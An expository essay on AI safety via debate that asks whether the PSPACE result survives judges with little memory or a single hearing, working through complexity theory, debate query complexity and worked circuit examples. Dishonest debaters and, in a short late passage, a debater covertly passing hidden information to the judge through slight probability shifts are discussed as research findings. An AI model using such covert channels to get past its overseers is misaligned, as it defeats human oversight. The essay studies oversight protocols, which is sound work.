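# Does the PSPACE argument for AI debate survive judges with limited memory and attention?

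## The PSPACE argument and the judge it assumes

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to supervise AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who have to check them. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge who is weaker than either of them, and the judge decides who won. People can train an AI system by rating what it does, but the ratings stop being useful once the raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. The hope is that a person who could not find the flaw in an answer alone can still recognise it when a rival system points it out.

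The best-known argument for AI debate is a theorem from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. It shows that a judge with a modest amount of computing time, listening to two debaters with unlimited computing power, can correctly answer every question in a very large class called PSPACE. The theorem also assumes that the judge can store and reread the entire debate, which people and language models often cannot do. It is not obvious how much the result depends on this assumption.

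### The debate game

Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads everything and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues propose training the debaters by self-play, the method behind the Go program AlphaZero, in which a system plays against copies of itself and shifts towards whatever wins. After training, the debate is no longer needed because the opening answer is enough.

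"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and the judge, who likes the idea of somewhere warm, leans towards Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. This goes on until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. The full case for an answer is a tree containing every argument, every reply to it and every reply to that, and it is usually far too large to show to anyone. A debate follows one branch of the tree, and because both debaters chose their moves to win, the outcome of that branch is evidence about the whole tree.

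All of this depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues consider it an empirical question whether the claim is true in any particular setting. The theorem concerns an idealised setting in which it holds exactly.

### P, NP, PSPACE and log-space

The theorem deals with yes-or-no questions, where Alice argues that the answer is yes and Bob argues that it is no. A quantity is polynomial in the question's length, n, if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵.

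P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in time polynomial in the length of the input. One example is whether a given number is prime, where the length is the number of digits. NP contains the questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, such as whether a social network has k members who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of k members, but checking a proposed group of 300 requires looking up only 44,850 pairs.

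PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The number of possible games is enormous, but a computer can work through them one at a time, reusing the same memory.

Log-space is at the low-memory end. *The Rest of Space Complexity* (O'Connor, 2023) gives the usual definition, in which a machine has a read-only tape holding the question and a working tape whose length grows only with the logarithm of n, the length of the question. For a question a million characters long, twenty bits are enough to record one position, so a log-space machine can keep a few positions and counters. It can test whether a text reads the same backwards by moving one pointer in from each end, but it cannot store a copy of the text on its working tape.

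Log-space is contained in P, P in NP, and NP in PSPACE. A log-space machine has only polynomially many possible memory contents, so it either stops within polynomial time or loops forever. Checking a proof for an NP problem takes only polynomial memory, so a PSPACE machine can try every possible proof in turn, erasing each one before writing the next.

### From no debater to a long debate

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time rule H, which takes the question q and whatever the debaters said and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. With no debaters, the judge can answer only questions in P. If Alice alone may make one statement x, the answer is yes when some x makes H return 1, which is the definition of NP. If Bob may reply with a statement y, Alice has to find an x that makes H return 1 whatever Bob replies. In the notation below, ∃x means "there is an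 x such that" and ∀y means "for every y".

| Statements | The answer is yes when | Class | Training counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | H(q) = 1 | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P | two-round games |
| a fixed number k | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … : H(q, x₀, …) = 1, with k statements | ΣₖP | k-round games |
| polynomially many | the same pattern, with the number growing with n | PSPACE | games of variable length |

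The classes ΣₖP are the levels of the polynomial hierarchy. The last row is the theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer when the debaters play optimally over polynomially many statements.

### The proof, played as a game

Irving and colleagues prove the theorem in two lines, by citing a textbook result about quantified Boolean formulas. These are statements about true-or-false variables in which every variable carries an "exists" or a "for every". A set of course slides, *PSPACE-Completeness* (2020), has two tiny ones: ∀x ∃y (x ∨ y) is true, and ∀x ∃y (x ∧ y) is false, since no y can rescue a false x. (∨ is "or", ∧ is "and", ¬ is "not".)

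Such a formula is already a debate. Take

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z).

Alice sets x, Bob sets y, and Alice sets z. The judge then evaluates the formula with those values, and Alice wins if it is true. The second and third brackets together require exactly one of y and z to be true, which Alice can always arrange because she moves after Bob. If she sets x false, Bob can make the first bracket fail by setting y false, so she must set x true, and then she can always win. Only three of the eight possible settings make the formula true, so a judge who sampled settings at random would get a poor idea of who should win.

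The winner depends on the order of moves as well as on the brackets. If Alice had to set z before Bob set y, Bob would copy her value and win. Bob also has to play well, because if he answered Alice's bad opening by setting y true, she could still win.

The judge did no searching and only evaluated the formula once, on the finished game. The obvious way to decide the formula alone is to explore a tree that doubles in size with every variable.

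We still need to turn an arbitrary PSPACE question into such a game. Suppose a program answers the question using s bits of memory, where s is polynomial in n. A snapshot is the complete state of the program at one moment. There are at most 2^s snapshots, and a program that returns to an old snapshot loops forever, so a program that answers yes does so within 2^s steps. The answer is therefore yes exactly when the program gets from the starting snapshot u to the accepting snapshot w in at most 2^s steps.

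That holds exactly when there is a midpoint v such that the program gets from u to v and from v to w in at most half that number of steps each. Writing out both halves would double the formula's length at each of s levels, making it exponentially long. Ziegler's lecture slides avoid this by stating the half-length claim once, after a "for every": there is a v such that, for every one of the two pairs (u, v) and (v, w), the shorter claim holds. Each level then adds a length proportional to s, so the whole formula has length of order s².

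In the debate, Alice names the midpoint snapshot and Bob names the half he disputes. They keep halving the disputed part this way, and after s rounds they are arguing about a single step of the program, which the judge checks. If the answer is yes, Alice names the true midpoint each time, and every claim Bob can attack is true. If the answer is no, at least one half is false whatever midpoint Alice names, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob picks a false half each time, so the step the judge checks is also false.

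When s = 1,000, the program may run for up to 2^1000 steps, more than any physical computer will ever carry out. The debate takes 1,000 rounds, and in total Alice writes a million bits and Bob writes a thousand. Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to a count of the primes below a given number.

Debate with this kind of judge cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. A machine with polynomial memory can play out all possible debates one after another, keeping only the current line of play and who is winning at each point, and so compute the result of perfect play. Negating a statement with alternating quantifiers swaps every "exists" with a "for every". The two winning conditions are therefore exact complements, and one debater always has a winning strategy, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate is efficient with your time*.

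### What the theorem asks of its judge

The judge runs in polynomial time, which is a modest requirement in complexity theory but can be far more time than a person has. The judge is also exact. It is modeled as a function, H, so it returns the same verdict on the same debate every time, unaffected by fatigue or by which debater is more fluent. Later theory keeps this assumption but tries to use less human judgment. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that returns a fixed yes or no to any question, with the aim of consulting it as rarely as possible. This reduces the demand on human time but still treats the oracle's answers as the truth.

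The theorem's judge has the whole transcript. Every statement is an input to H, so the judge can compare statement 3 with statement 900 as easily as with statement 4. The theorem also assumes that the debaters play optimally. In the halving game, Bob has to know which half is false, and finding out may take as long as running the program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues restate the theorem with "unbounded debaters" and cite more recent work that gives similar guarantees for debaters with limited computing power.

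The theorem guarantees only that we can choose a suitable judge for each problem, not that an existing judge, with particular habits and blind spots, will do. Irving and colleagues read the result as evidence that there is a threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' abilities limit debate, and they leave open whether people are above it.

"AI Safety via Debate" states, "These complexity class arguments are analogies only", and says that practical machine learning probably won't reach all of PSPACE. It concludes from the theorem that weak supervision need not, in principle, limit what a well-trained system can do. The paper's one experiment uses images of handwritten digits, which is far from the theorem's setting.

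"AI safety via debate" considers a judge with limited memory, who can follow only three consecutive statements at a time in a debate of 100. It notes that debate still equals PSPACE under this limit as long as each statement has polynomial size, though people judging this way may do worse. The size condition matters a lot because a polynomial-size statement can hold a complete snapshot, a thousand bits in the example above, and a judge with only a few pointers and counters could not store even one.

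### Four properties of a judge

Limited judges differ in how much they can store. The theorem's judge can store the whole transcript, another may be able to store only one snapshot, and a log-space judge can store neither.

They also differ in whether the transcript is rereadable, so the judge can return to any line, or hear-once, so a line is gone unless the judge noted it. The lecture notes *CISC 462 — Lecture 24* show how much this matters even with a single speaker. A log-space judge who can reread the speaker's text can check a proof for any question in NP. If the same judge can read the text only once, from left to right, they can check proofs only for questions in a class called NL. The standard example of an NL question is whether a network of one-way links has a route from one point to another.

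Suppose the speaker claims that some setting of the variables makes a long formula true, and writes the setting down. A judge who can reread checks the formula one bracket at a time, looking up the few variables in each. A hear-once judge would have to remember the whole setting. The speaker could repeat the values before each bracket, but could then change one along the way, and the judge would have no notes to check it against. A route is easier to check because the judge only has to keep the current point and the next one in mind.

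Some judges flip coins, which are public if the debaters see the results and secret if they don't. An OpenAI proof from October 2026 shows that anything a log-space machine can decide with random choices and a small chance of error, it can also decide without them (Lance Fortnow lists the proof in *Open No More*, 2026, on the blog Computational Complexity). So if coins help a log-space judge in a debate, they do so by affecting the debaters, because a liar who doesn't know which line the judge will check has to make every line withstand a check.

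Debates also differ in length. The table above shows what a polynomial-time judge loses when the number of rounds is fixed. Even without a fixed number, such a judge limits the length of the debate because it has time to read only polynomially many statements. A limit on memory alone sets no such cap, so for small-memory judges the length of the debate is a separate choice.

### Is P smaller than PSPACE?

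If a log-space judge hears the debate once and hides nothing from the debaters, debate can settle only questions in P, rather than all those in PSPACE. This is a loss only if P is smaller than PSPACE, which nobody has proved.

In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, Williams (2025) writes that P ≠ PSPACE is widely believed but that there has been little progress towards proving it. Williams made progress by showing that any computation of t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, can be done in about √(t log t) memory. It follows that some problems solvable with memory proportional to the input length n take close to n² steps. Proving P ≠ PSPACE requires showing that some such problem takes more than n^k steps for every k. It would be enough to show that t steps can be simulated in t^ε memory for every ε above zero.

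A proof that P ≠ NP would also show that P ≠ PSPACE. On 3 December 2026, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow still considered P versus NP open and did not expect to live to see a proof. The AI-made proofs that autumn had not changed this. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, in November, but Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

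P ≠ PSPACE is widely believed but unproven, and even widely used assumptions in complexity theory can turn out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem, takes exponential time (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson lowered his odds on P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after that refutation, then raised them to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. The odds on P ≠ PSPACE should be at least as high, because P ≠ NP implies it. By contrast, log-space and PSPACE are known to differ, by the space hierarchy theorem, which shows that enough extra memory always lets a machine solve more problems.

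## A judge with little memory who can reread the record

A log-space judge cannot store a debate, but if it can reread the transcript, debate can still settle every question in PSPACE.

The formula game shows how. Suppose each bracket of the formula, called a clause, joins at most three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. Drucker notes in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* that deciding who wins this version is PSPACE-complete, so every question in PSPACE translates efficiently into a game of this kind. We can split longer clauses by adding variables that Alice sets at the end of the game. For example, (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d) becomes (a ∨ b ∨ t) ∧ (¬t ∨ c ∨ d). Alice can choose t so that both new clauses hold exactly when at least one of the four original literals is true.

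At the end of the game, the transcript is a list of moves, one bit per variable. The judge goes through the clauses one at a time, looking up the three moves each one mentions and checking that at least one literal is true. With 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses, this takes 12,000 look-ups. The judge must remember the number of the clause (12 bits), which of its three literals comes next (2 bits), the number of that variable (10 bits) and whether the clause already has a true literal (1 bit). That makes 25 bits of notes for a transcript of 1,000 bits, and a game twice the size needs only two more bits of notes. The judge does not have to store the formula either, because a log-space machine can do the translation and recompute any clause when needed.

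The halving game works too, even though each of its snapshots may be a thousand bits long. At the end, the judge compares the snapshots on either side of the disputed step. The left one is the midpoint Alice named in the last round in which Bob chose the second half, and the right one is the midpoint she named in the last round in which he chose the first half. If Bob never chose the second half, the left snapshot is the starting one, and if he never chose the first half, the right snapshot is the accepting one. The judge finds these rounds by scanning Bob's choices and remembers only the round numbers. Each bit of a snapshot depends on only a few neighbouring bits of the snapshot before it, so the judge can compare the two a few bits at a time.

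A log-space judge always finishes in polynomial time, so it cannot settle more questions than the theorem's judge can. If it can reread a transcript of polynomial length, it can settle exactly the same questions. Needing less memory does not reduce the amount of reading, though, and 12,000 look-ups would take a person a long day.

### A voter too busy to follow the debate

*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) describes a voter who is "too busy to catch more than a very small number of bits" of a debate between two candidates. The judge has polynomial time and may read the whole question. After the debate, the judge tosses coins and reads only the parts of the transcript they select. If the answer is yes, Alice can play so that she wins however the coins fall. If the answer is no, Bob can play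 so that the judge sides with Alice at most half the time. Repeating the check a few times makes that chance as small as desired.

They prove that PSPACE is exactly the class of questions that this judge can settle by flipping O(log n) coins and reading a constant number of bits. Here O(log n) means at most a fixed multiple of log n. The number of bits does not grow with the length of the question.

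The proof has two steps, and in the first the judge still reads a few whole rounds. Two random moves from the ordinary formula game would give the judge almost no information, so Condon and colleagues make each round carry more. In every round, a debater writes down a tree of their own replies to all the challenges the opponent has made so far. Honest trees only grow, so the last tree contains all the earlier ones. Alice's final tree and Bob's final tree share exactly one path. If that path sets every variable, the judge puts the values into the formula to decide who won.

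A debater who is going to lose can try to stall by changing earlier replies or misreporting the opponent's, so that the shared path never reaches full length. If that happens, the judge picks one of Alice's rounds at random, reads it with Bob's round just before it, compares each with the same debater's final tree, and checks that Alice has incorporated Bob's latest reply. With n variables and g rounds, the judge chooses among (g − 3)/2 of Alice's rounds, and a lying Alice can pass the check in at most n − 1 of them. For 100 variables and 4,003 rounds, her chance of passing is at most 99 in 2,000, just under 5%.

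The second step cuts the reading from whole rounds to single bits. The debaters write every move in an error-correcting code, which makes any two different messages differ in a large share of their places. After the last round, Alice adds one long message that contains, for each way the judge's coins could fall, a proof that the judge from the first step would have ruled for her on the rounds those coins select. O(log n) coins can fall in only polynomially many ways, so all the proofs fit in a message of polynomial length. They are probabilistically checkable proofs. The PCP theorem, proved a few years earlier, shows that proofs of NP claims can be written so that a judge who reads a constant number of randomly chosen bits catches a false claim at least half the time.

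The code stops Alice from proving something about a move that differs by one bit from the move Bob made. In plain text the judge would almost never look at that bit, but in coded text the difference shows up in many places. Bob could try to wreck the proofs by writing nonsense instead of a coded move, so Alice also wins if she proves that one of the moves the judge would have read is far from anything the code allows.

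This makes the debate much longer. Drucker estimates that the 1995 approach lengthens it at least cubically, even with modern checkable proofs, and gives a construction whose length is nearly proportional to the size of the original judge's rule written as a circuit. The new construction uses codes designed for two-way conversation over a noisy line. In both constructions, each coded bit mixes many bits of the original message, so a person who read the selected bits and applied the rule would learn who won but not why.

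### Letting Bob say where to look

In the 1995 debate, the judge flips coins to choose which parts of the record to read. Bob could choose instead, since he benefits from pointing to the weakest part of Alice's case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build on this idea and use Debate Query Complexity to measure how much the judge must read.

Let f be a function that answers yes or no to every n-bit question. Alice and Bob debate the answer for k rounds, taking turns to write one bit each per round. The judge then reads at most ℓ bits in total from the question and the transcript, and can choose each bit based on those it has already read. The judge follows a fixed rule with no randomness. This counts as a debate for f if, on every question, the debater who is right can force the correct verdict whatever the other does. The Debate Query Complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest ℓ for which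 such a debate exists. DQC doesn't limit k or how long the judge thinks between reads. It does count reads of the question, which Condon and colleagues do not count.

The main technique is pointing to the error, which the papers call cross-examination. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, a 2020 progress report on AI debate, trace the idea to a conversation with Chelsea Voss. Suppose a circuit of s gates computes f. Each gate takes two bits, from the question or from earlier gates, and outputs one bit by a fixed rule such as "and" or "or". Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs, or names the output gate if Alice herself wrote "no" there. The judge reads Bob's gate number, which takes log s bits (all logarithms here are to base 2), and then three more bits, the output Alice wrote for that gate and its two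 inputs. This gives

DQC(f) ≤ log s + 3.

If the answer is yes, an honest Alice writes the true values and every gate passes, so Bob has no failed gate to point to. If the answer is no and Alice still claims yes, at least one gate must fail. Otherwise each value would follow correctly from the question and the values before it, and the last value would be the true answer, no.

### A circuit worked by hand

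Suppose the question is whether the nine-bit string 101101000 contains an odd number of ones. It contains four, so the answer is no. A judge working alone has to read all nine bits, because changing any one of them changes the answer.

An exclusive-or gate, written ⊕, outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. A chain of eight such gates tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The last gate's correct output is 0, but Alice wants to claim it is 1, so she has to lie about at least one gate. She lies about gate 4.

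| Gate | Rule | True value | Alice writes | Follows from what she wrote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bit 1 ⊕ bit 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | gate 1 ⊕ bit 3 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | gate 2 ⊕ bit 4 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | gate 3 ⊕ bit 5 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 5 | gate 4 ⊕ bit 6 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 6 | gate 5 ⊕ bit 7 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 7 | gate 6 ⊕ bit 8 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 8 | gate 7 ⊕ bit 9 | 0 | 1 | yes |

Bob names gate 4, which takes three bits because there are eight gates. The judge reads those three bits, then gate 3 (1), bit 5 of the question (0) and gate 4 (0). Since 1 ⊕ 0 is 1, not 0, Alice loses after six reads.

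Everything Alice wrote from gate 4 onwards is false, but only gate 4 fails the check. If Bob names gate 5, the judge sees 0 ⊕ 1 = 1, finds nothing wrong and rules for Alice. Bob therefore has to find the step where the calculation went wrong, and knowing that the conclusion or even a particular line is false is not enough.

For a string of a million bits, the chain has 999,999 gates. Bob needs 20 bits to name one, so the judge makes 23 reads, which is close to the minimum. Each read can depend on what the last one returned, so the number of places the judge might look at roughly doubles with each read, and ℓ reads can reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 places. If the answer can depend on any bit of the question, the judge's rule must be able to reach all n bits, so ℓ must be at least log n. For a million bits, 19 reads are too few because they can reach only 524,287 places, while 20 reads can reach 1,048,575.

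The debaters can also debate a circuit without Alice writing out the whole calculation. They start at the output and work back towards the question. At an "or" gate that Alice says outputs 1, she names an input that she says is 1. At an "and" gate, Bob names an input that he says is 0. They end at a bit of the question, and the judge reads that bit and the moves that led there. This takes at most one more read than the circuit's depth, the length of its longest path. The method suits shallow circuits because the transcript is short. But a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000 can take 1,001 reads, compared with 23 for pointing to the error in a full calculation.

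The minimum is log n reads, and nobody is likely to prove soon that some problem in P needs noticeably more. By the bound above, a problem that needed log n + 6 reads would need circuits with at least 8n gates, but the best such lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit problem is about 5n.

### Debating the judge's own calculation

So far, Alice has written out a calculation that answers the question directly, but for a hard question that calculation may be astronomically long. For PSPACE, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have her write out a judge's calculation instead. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate with a polynomial-time judge in mind. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, how that judge would evaluate the finished transcript, and Bob points to an error. If that judge's rule is a circuit of m gates, the actual judge needs at most log m + 3 reads.

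In the formula game with 4,000 clauses, the circuit uses two "or" gates to check each clause and 3,999 "and" gates to join the results, for a total of 11,999 gates (counting a negation as part of the gate that uses it). Bob can name any gate in 14 bits, so the judge makes 17 reads instead of 12,000. The judge also needs almost no memory, provided the circuit is regular enough that the judge can use a gate's number to work out where its inputs are.

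Since m is polynomial in n, log m is a fixed multiple of log n, and every question in PSPACE needs only O(log n) reads. The full theorem is

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }.

The "/poly" means that the computer also gets an advice string for each question length. The advice has polynomial length and can be anything, but it must be the same for all questions of that length. The theorem needs it because DQC treats each length separately, so the judge for 1,000-bit questions may have nothing in common with the judge for 1,001-bit questions. One bit of advice per length is enough to solve some problems that no program can solve without advice, such as one whose answer depends only on the question's length, in a pattern that no program can compute.

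Conversely, the theorem shows that any problem debate can solve with O(log n) reads is in PSPACE/poly. A judge who makes a·log n reads can reach fewer than n^a places in the debate, so the advice string can hold a polynomial-length table describing the judge's entire rule. Even if the debate is extremely long, the debaters can drop every round that the judge could never read. An honest debater's later moves may depend on what the opponent wrote in a dropped round, but the honest debater can imagine any reply there and continue, since the winning strategy works against every reply. This leaves a polynomial-length debate with a polynomial-time judge, which the PSPACE theorem covers.

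Repeating the technique does not reduce the number of reads further. A judge who makes ℓ reads may need a circuit of about 2^ℓ gates, and pointing to an error in that circuit takes ℓ + 3 reads.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 reads, "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem". That is right for parity and other problems with circuits about as large as the input, but for harder problems it is right only up to a constant factor. If the judge's rule for a million-bit input takes 10^12 gates, the bound is 43 reads, and each further factor of a million adds 20 more. These numbers are still tiny compared with a transcript of 10^12 bits.

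### Why coins hardly help this judge

Condon and colleagues' judge reads a constant number of bits, while the judge here must read at least log n. The numbers differ because only the second count includes bits read from the question. When those bits count, letting the judge flip coins cannot bring the total far below log n.

To see why, pick any position i in the question and take two questions that differ only in bit i and have opposite answers. Let Alice play as she honestly would on the question whose answer is yes, and let Bob play as he honestly would on the other. The resulting transcript fits both questions, so the judge can tell them apart only by reading bit i. For any outcome of the judge's coin flips, a judge who makes fewer than log n − 3 reads can reach fewer than n/8 of the positions. In at least seven eighths of the pairs, this judge therefore gives the same verdict on both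 questions and is wrong on one. The error rate is at least 7/16, which exceeds the 1/3 that the definition allows.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show how to remove the judge's coins. If a judge with coins needs q reads in a debate of k rounds, a judge without them needs fewer than q + log(2k + n) + 10. They replace the coins with a majority vote among 12(2k + n) fixed versions of the judge, write the whole vote as one circuit, and let the debaters point to an error in that circuit. The logarithm appears because the judge needs about log n bits to specify one place in a polynomially long record, whether those bits come from coins or from Bob.

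### What the small number of reads depends on

The judge never looks at most of the transcript, so the protocol must prevent anyone from altering it. Suppose that in the example above Alice can change her record after Bob has named gate 4. She changes gate 3 from 1 to 0. The judge now reads 0 ⊕ 0 = 0, finds gate 4 correct, and rules for her. Gate 3 no longer follows from its inputs, but Bob has already used his challenge. A judge who reread the whole record would notice, as would one who had taken a short fingerprint of it before Bob spoke.

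Bob also has to be able to find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the case of debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. The post *Debate update* argues that in natural-language debates, a dishonest debater can often build arguments whose flaw the opponent cannot find.

The debaters also have to know the judge's rule, because Alice writes out the judge's calculation. If the judge is a language model or some other opaque system, the debaters cannot exploit its structure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this "verifier opacity" and list as an open problem whether it changes the number of reads.

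Much depends on how much of the rule is opaque. Suppose the rule is explicit except at certain steps, where a person answers a small question, such as whether a passage is clear. The person is then an oracle, and a theorem "relativizes" if it still holds when everyone can consult the oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, note that the PSPACE theorem for debate relativizes, while the corresponding theorem for a single speaker, IP = PSPACE, does not. If the result depends on every answer from the oracle, a judge with one speaker has to check them all. With a second debater, Alice writes down all the answers, Bob names a false one, and the judge consults the oracle once. The 1995 construction does worse because its checkable proofs rely on turning a calculation into algebra. Fortnow argues that the related techniques for interactive proofs fail to relativize because they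 use algebraic properties that a black box need not have.

The single consultation is enough only if Bob can predict the oracle. Otherwise he has to consult it himself to find a false answer, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a lower bound on how often. Suppose Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims over d levels, and only the oracle can judge the sub-claims at the bottom. Let ρ measure how easily a few well-hidden errors can flip the result at each level (the paper uses fractional block sensitivity). Then Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d consultations. Suppose each claim has 99 sub-claims. If a claim stands when most of them hold, and Alice says that two thirds do, ρ is about 4, because if the claim is false she must be lying about roughly a quarter of the sub-claims she calls true. If a claim needs all 99 to hold, one lie is enough and ρ is 99. Over three levels,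 that is on the order of 64 consultations in the first case and 970,299 in the second, which is every sub-claim at the bottom level.

This bound applies to any method that treats the oracle as a black box. Beating it would require using the oracle's internal workings, and according to the paper, it is implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment in the way the algebraic proofs require. An opaque judge is therefore a small problem when the debaters know how it would answer each small question, and possibly a large one when they don't. If the verdict is a single overall impression of the debate, there are no intermediate steps to write out, so a debater cannot point to the step that contains the error.

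The last check also has to be exact. If the judge gets it wrong one time in ten, the debate comes out wrong one time in ten, since nothing else in the transcript affects the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes an earlier protocol for noisy judgments, in which Alice states the probability that each step gives a 1 and Bob may dispute one of her figures. The judge then draws 192·d²·log 100 fresh samples of the disputed step, where d is 150 times K, and K measures how strongly small errors in the steps can affect the final result. Even with K = 1, that is about 20 to 30 million samples, depending on the base of the logarithm. This number does not grow with the length of the calculation, but no person could make that many judgments.

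The samples also have to be independent, but a person's judgments depend on their earlier opinions. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists systematic human error as a major problem for debate. It describes human biases as highly correlated over time and between judges, so asking again, or asking someone else, may just reproduce the mistake. The tolerance also lets Alice shift every probability slightly in a direction she prefers, by too little for the judge's test to detect. Holland and colleagues show that she can use these shifts to pass the judge information about something other than the question, in an amount that can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while still winning debates in which she is right.

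Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debates between real language models would show the logarithmic scaling, but they report no experiments. If the judge is a model whose weights are public, its rule is not opaque for the theorem's purposes, since the debaters can run it. A model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token it reads. At about a thousand gates per operation, reading a transcript of 100,000 tokens takes around 2 × 10^19 gates, so Bob could name any gate in 65 bits. The judge could then establish in 68 reads what the model would have concluded from the whole transcript, though that conclusion may still be wrong.

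Honest mistakes by the debaters would also be a problem. Bob wins by pointing to any wrong step, so a slip loses Alice the debate just as a lie would. If Alice is a language model that writes out a million steps and gets one in 100,000 wrong, she makes about ten mistakes per debate on average, and her chance of making none is about 1 in 22,000.

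## A judge who hears the debate once and keeps a few notes

The judges so far could reread any line of the transcript. Suppose instead that a log-space judge hears each line once and keeps only a few pointers and counters as notes. The judge uses no randomness and can still reread the question, and both debaters hear everything. Debate with this judge settles exactly the questions in P, so the PSPACE theorem fails for this judge if P is smaller than PSPACE.

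The result is much older than AI debate. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, in *Alternation* (1981), studied an imaginary computer that can branch in two ways. An "exists" branch succeeds if at least one of its continuations does, and a "for every" branch succeeds only if all of them do. Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, in *The Complexity of Debate Checking* (2014), showed that such a computer amounts to a debate. Alice makes the "exists" choices, Bob makes the "for every" choices, and the judge is the ordinary computer that receives their choices. In their model the debaters send one symbol at a time, because a long message that the judge could reread would act as extra memory.

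Chandra and colleagues proved that this kind of branching moves each class up one level. Log-space becomes P, P becomes PSPACE, and PSPACE becomes EXPTIME, the questions a computer can answer in exponential time. Irving and colleagues use the step from P to PSPACE to support AI debate, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* traces the idea back to this work. The result that limits a forgetful judge is part of the same corollary.

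### Walking down a circuit

The debaters can use the method for shallow circuits above to settle what a circuit outputs. They walk back from the last gate to a bit of the question, with Alice choosing the path at "or" gates and Bob at "and" gates. The judge looks up that bit and rules for Alice if it is 1. The judge has to remember only their current position in the circuit. In lecture slides also titled *Alternation*, this judge is a five-line program whose only notes are the names of gates.

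Here is a circuit with five gates. The question is the four-bit string 1010, and Alice claims that gate 5 outputs 1.

| Gate | Rule | True value | Who chooses the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bit 1 ∧ bit 2 | 0 | Bob |
| 2 | bit 3 ∧ bit 4 | 0 | Bob |
| 3 | gate 1 ∨ gate 2 | 0 | Alice |
| 4 | bit 1 ∨ bit 2 | 1 | Alice |
| 5 | gate 3 ∧ gate 4 | 0 | Bob |

The judge notes "gate 5". Bob names gate 3, and the judge crosses out 5 and writes 3. Alice must now name gate 1 or gate 2, both of which are really 0, and she names gate 2. Bob names bit 4. The judge looks it up in the question, finds a 0 and rules for Bob. The judge never needed more than four bits of notes, enough to name one of nine places (five gates and four bits of the question).

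If Bob had named gate 4 at the start, Alice would have won by naming bit 1, which is 1. If the question had been 1011, Alice could have won whatever Bob did, because she could have answered gate 4 with bit 1, and gate 3 with gate 2, whose inputs would both be 1.

The same reasoning works for any circuit. If the current claim is true, Alice can always move to another true claim, and every move open to Bob leads to a true claim. If it is false, Bob can always move to another false claim, and every move open to Alice leads to a false claim. To handle "not" gates, the judge needs one more bit of memory to record whether Alice is now claiming a 1 or a 0. When the bit flips, the debaters swap roles.

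### Reaching every question in P

The run of any program can be laid out like a circuit, even when a question in P is not given as one. Chandra and colleagues use a table with one row for each time step and one column for each memory cell. Each entry depends on at most four neighbouring entries in the row above. The top row is the starting state, which the judge can read from the question.

Alice names the row and column where the program accepts. She states the four entries above that one, and the judge checks that the program's rule turns those four into the entry she claimed. Bob picks one of the four that he says is false. The judge keeps that one, forgets the other three, and the debate moves up a row. If Alice's original claim was false, at least one of her four entries must be false, since four true entries would have produced the correct result. Bob can therefore follow a false entry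 up to the top row, where the judge sees that it does not match the question.

For a program that uses a single memory tape and runs for a million steps, the table can have 10¹² entries. The judge needs 20 bits for the row, 20 for the column, and 30 for the five entries it compares (with 64 possible symbols), or 70 bits in all. As Minea notes in *Lecture 35* (2019), there is no room to store the table, only a pointer into it. However, the debate can last a million rounds.

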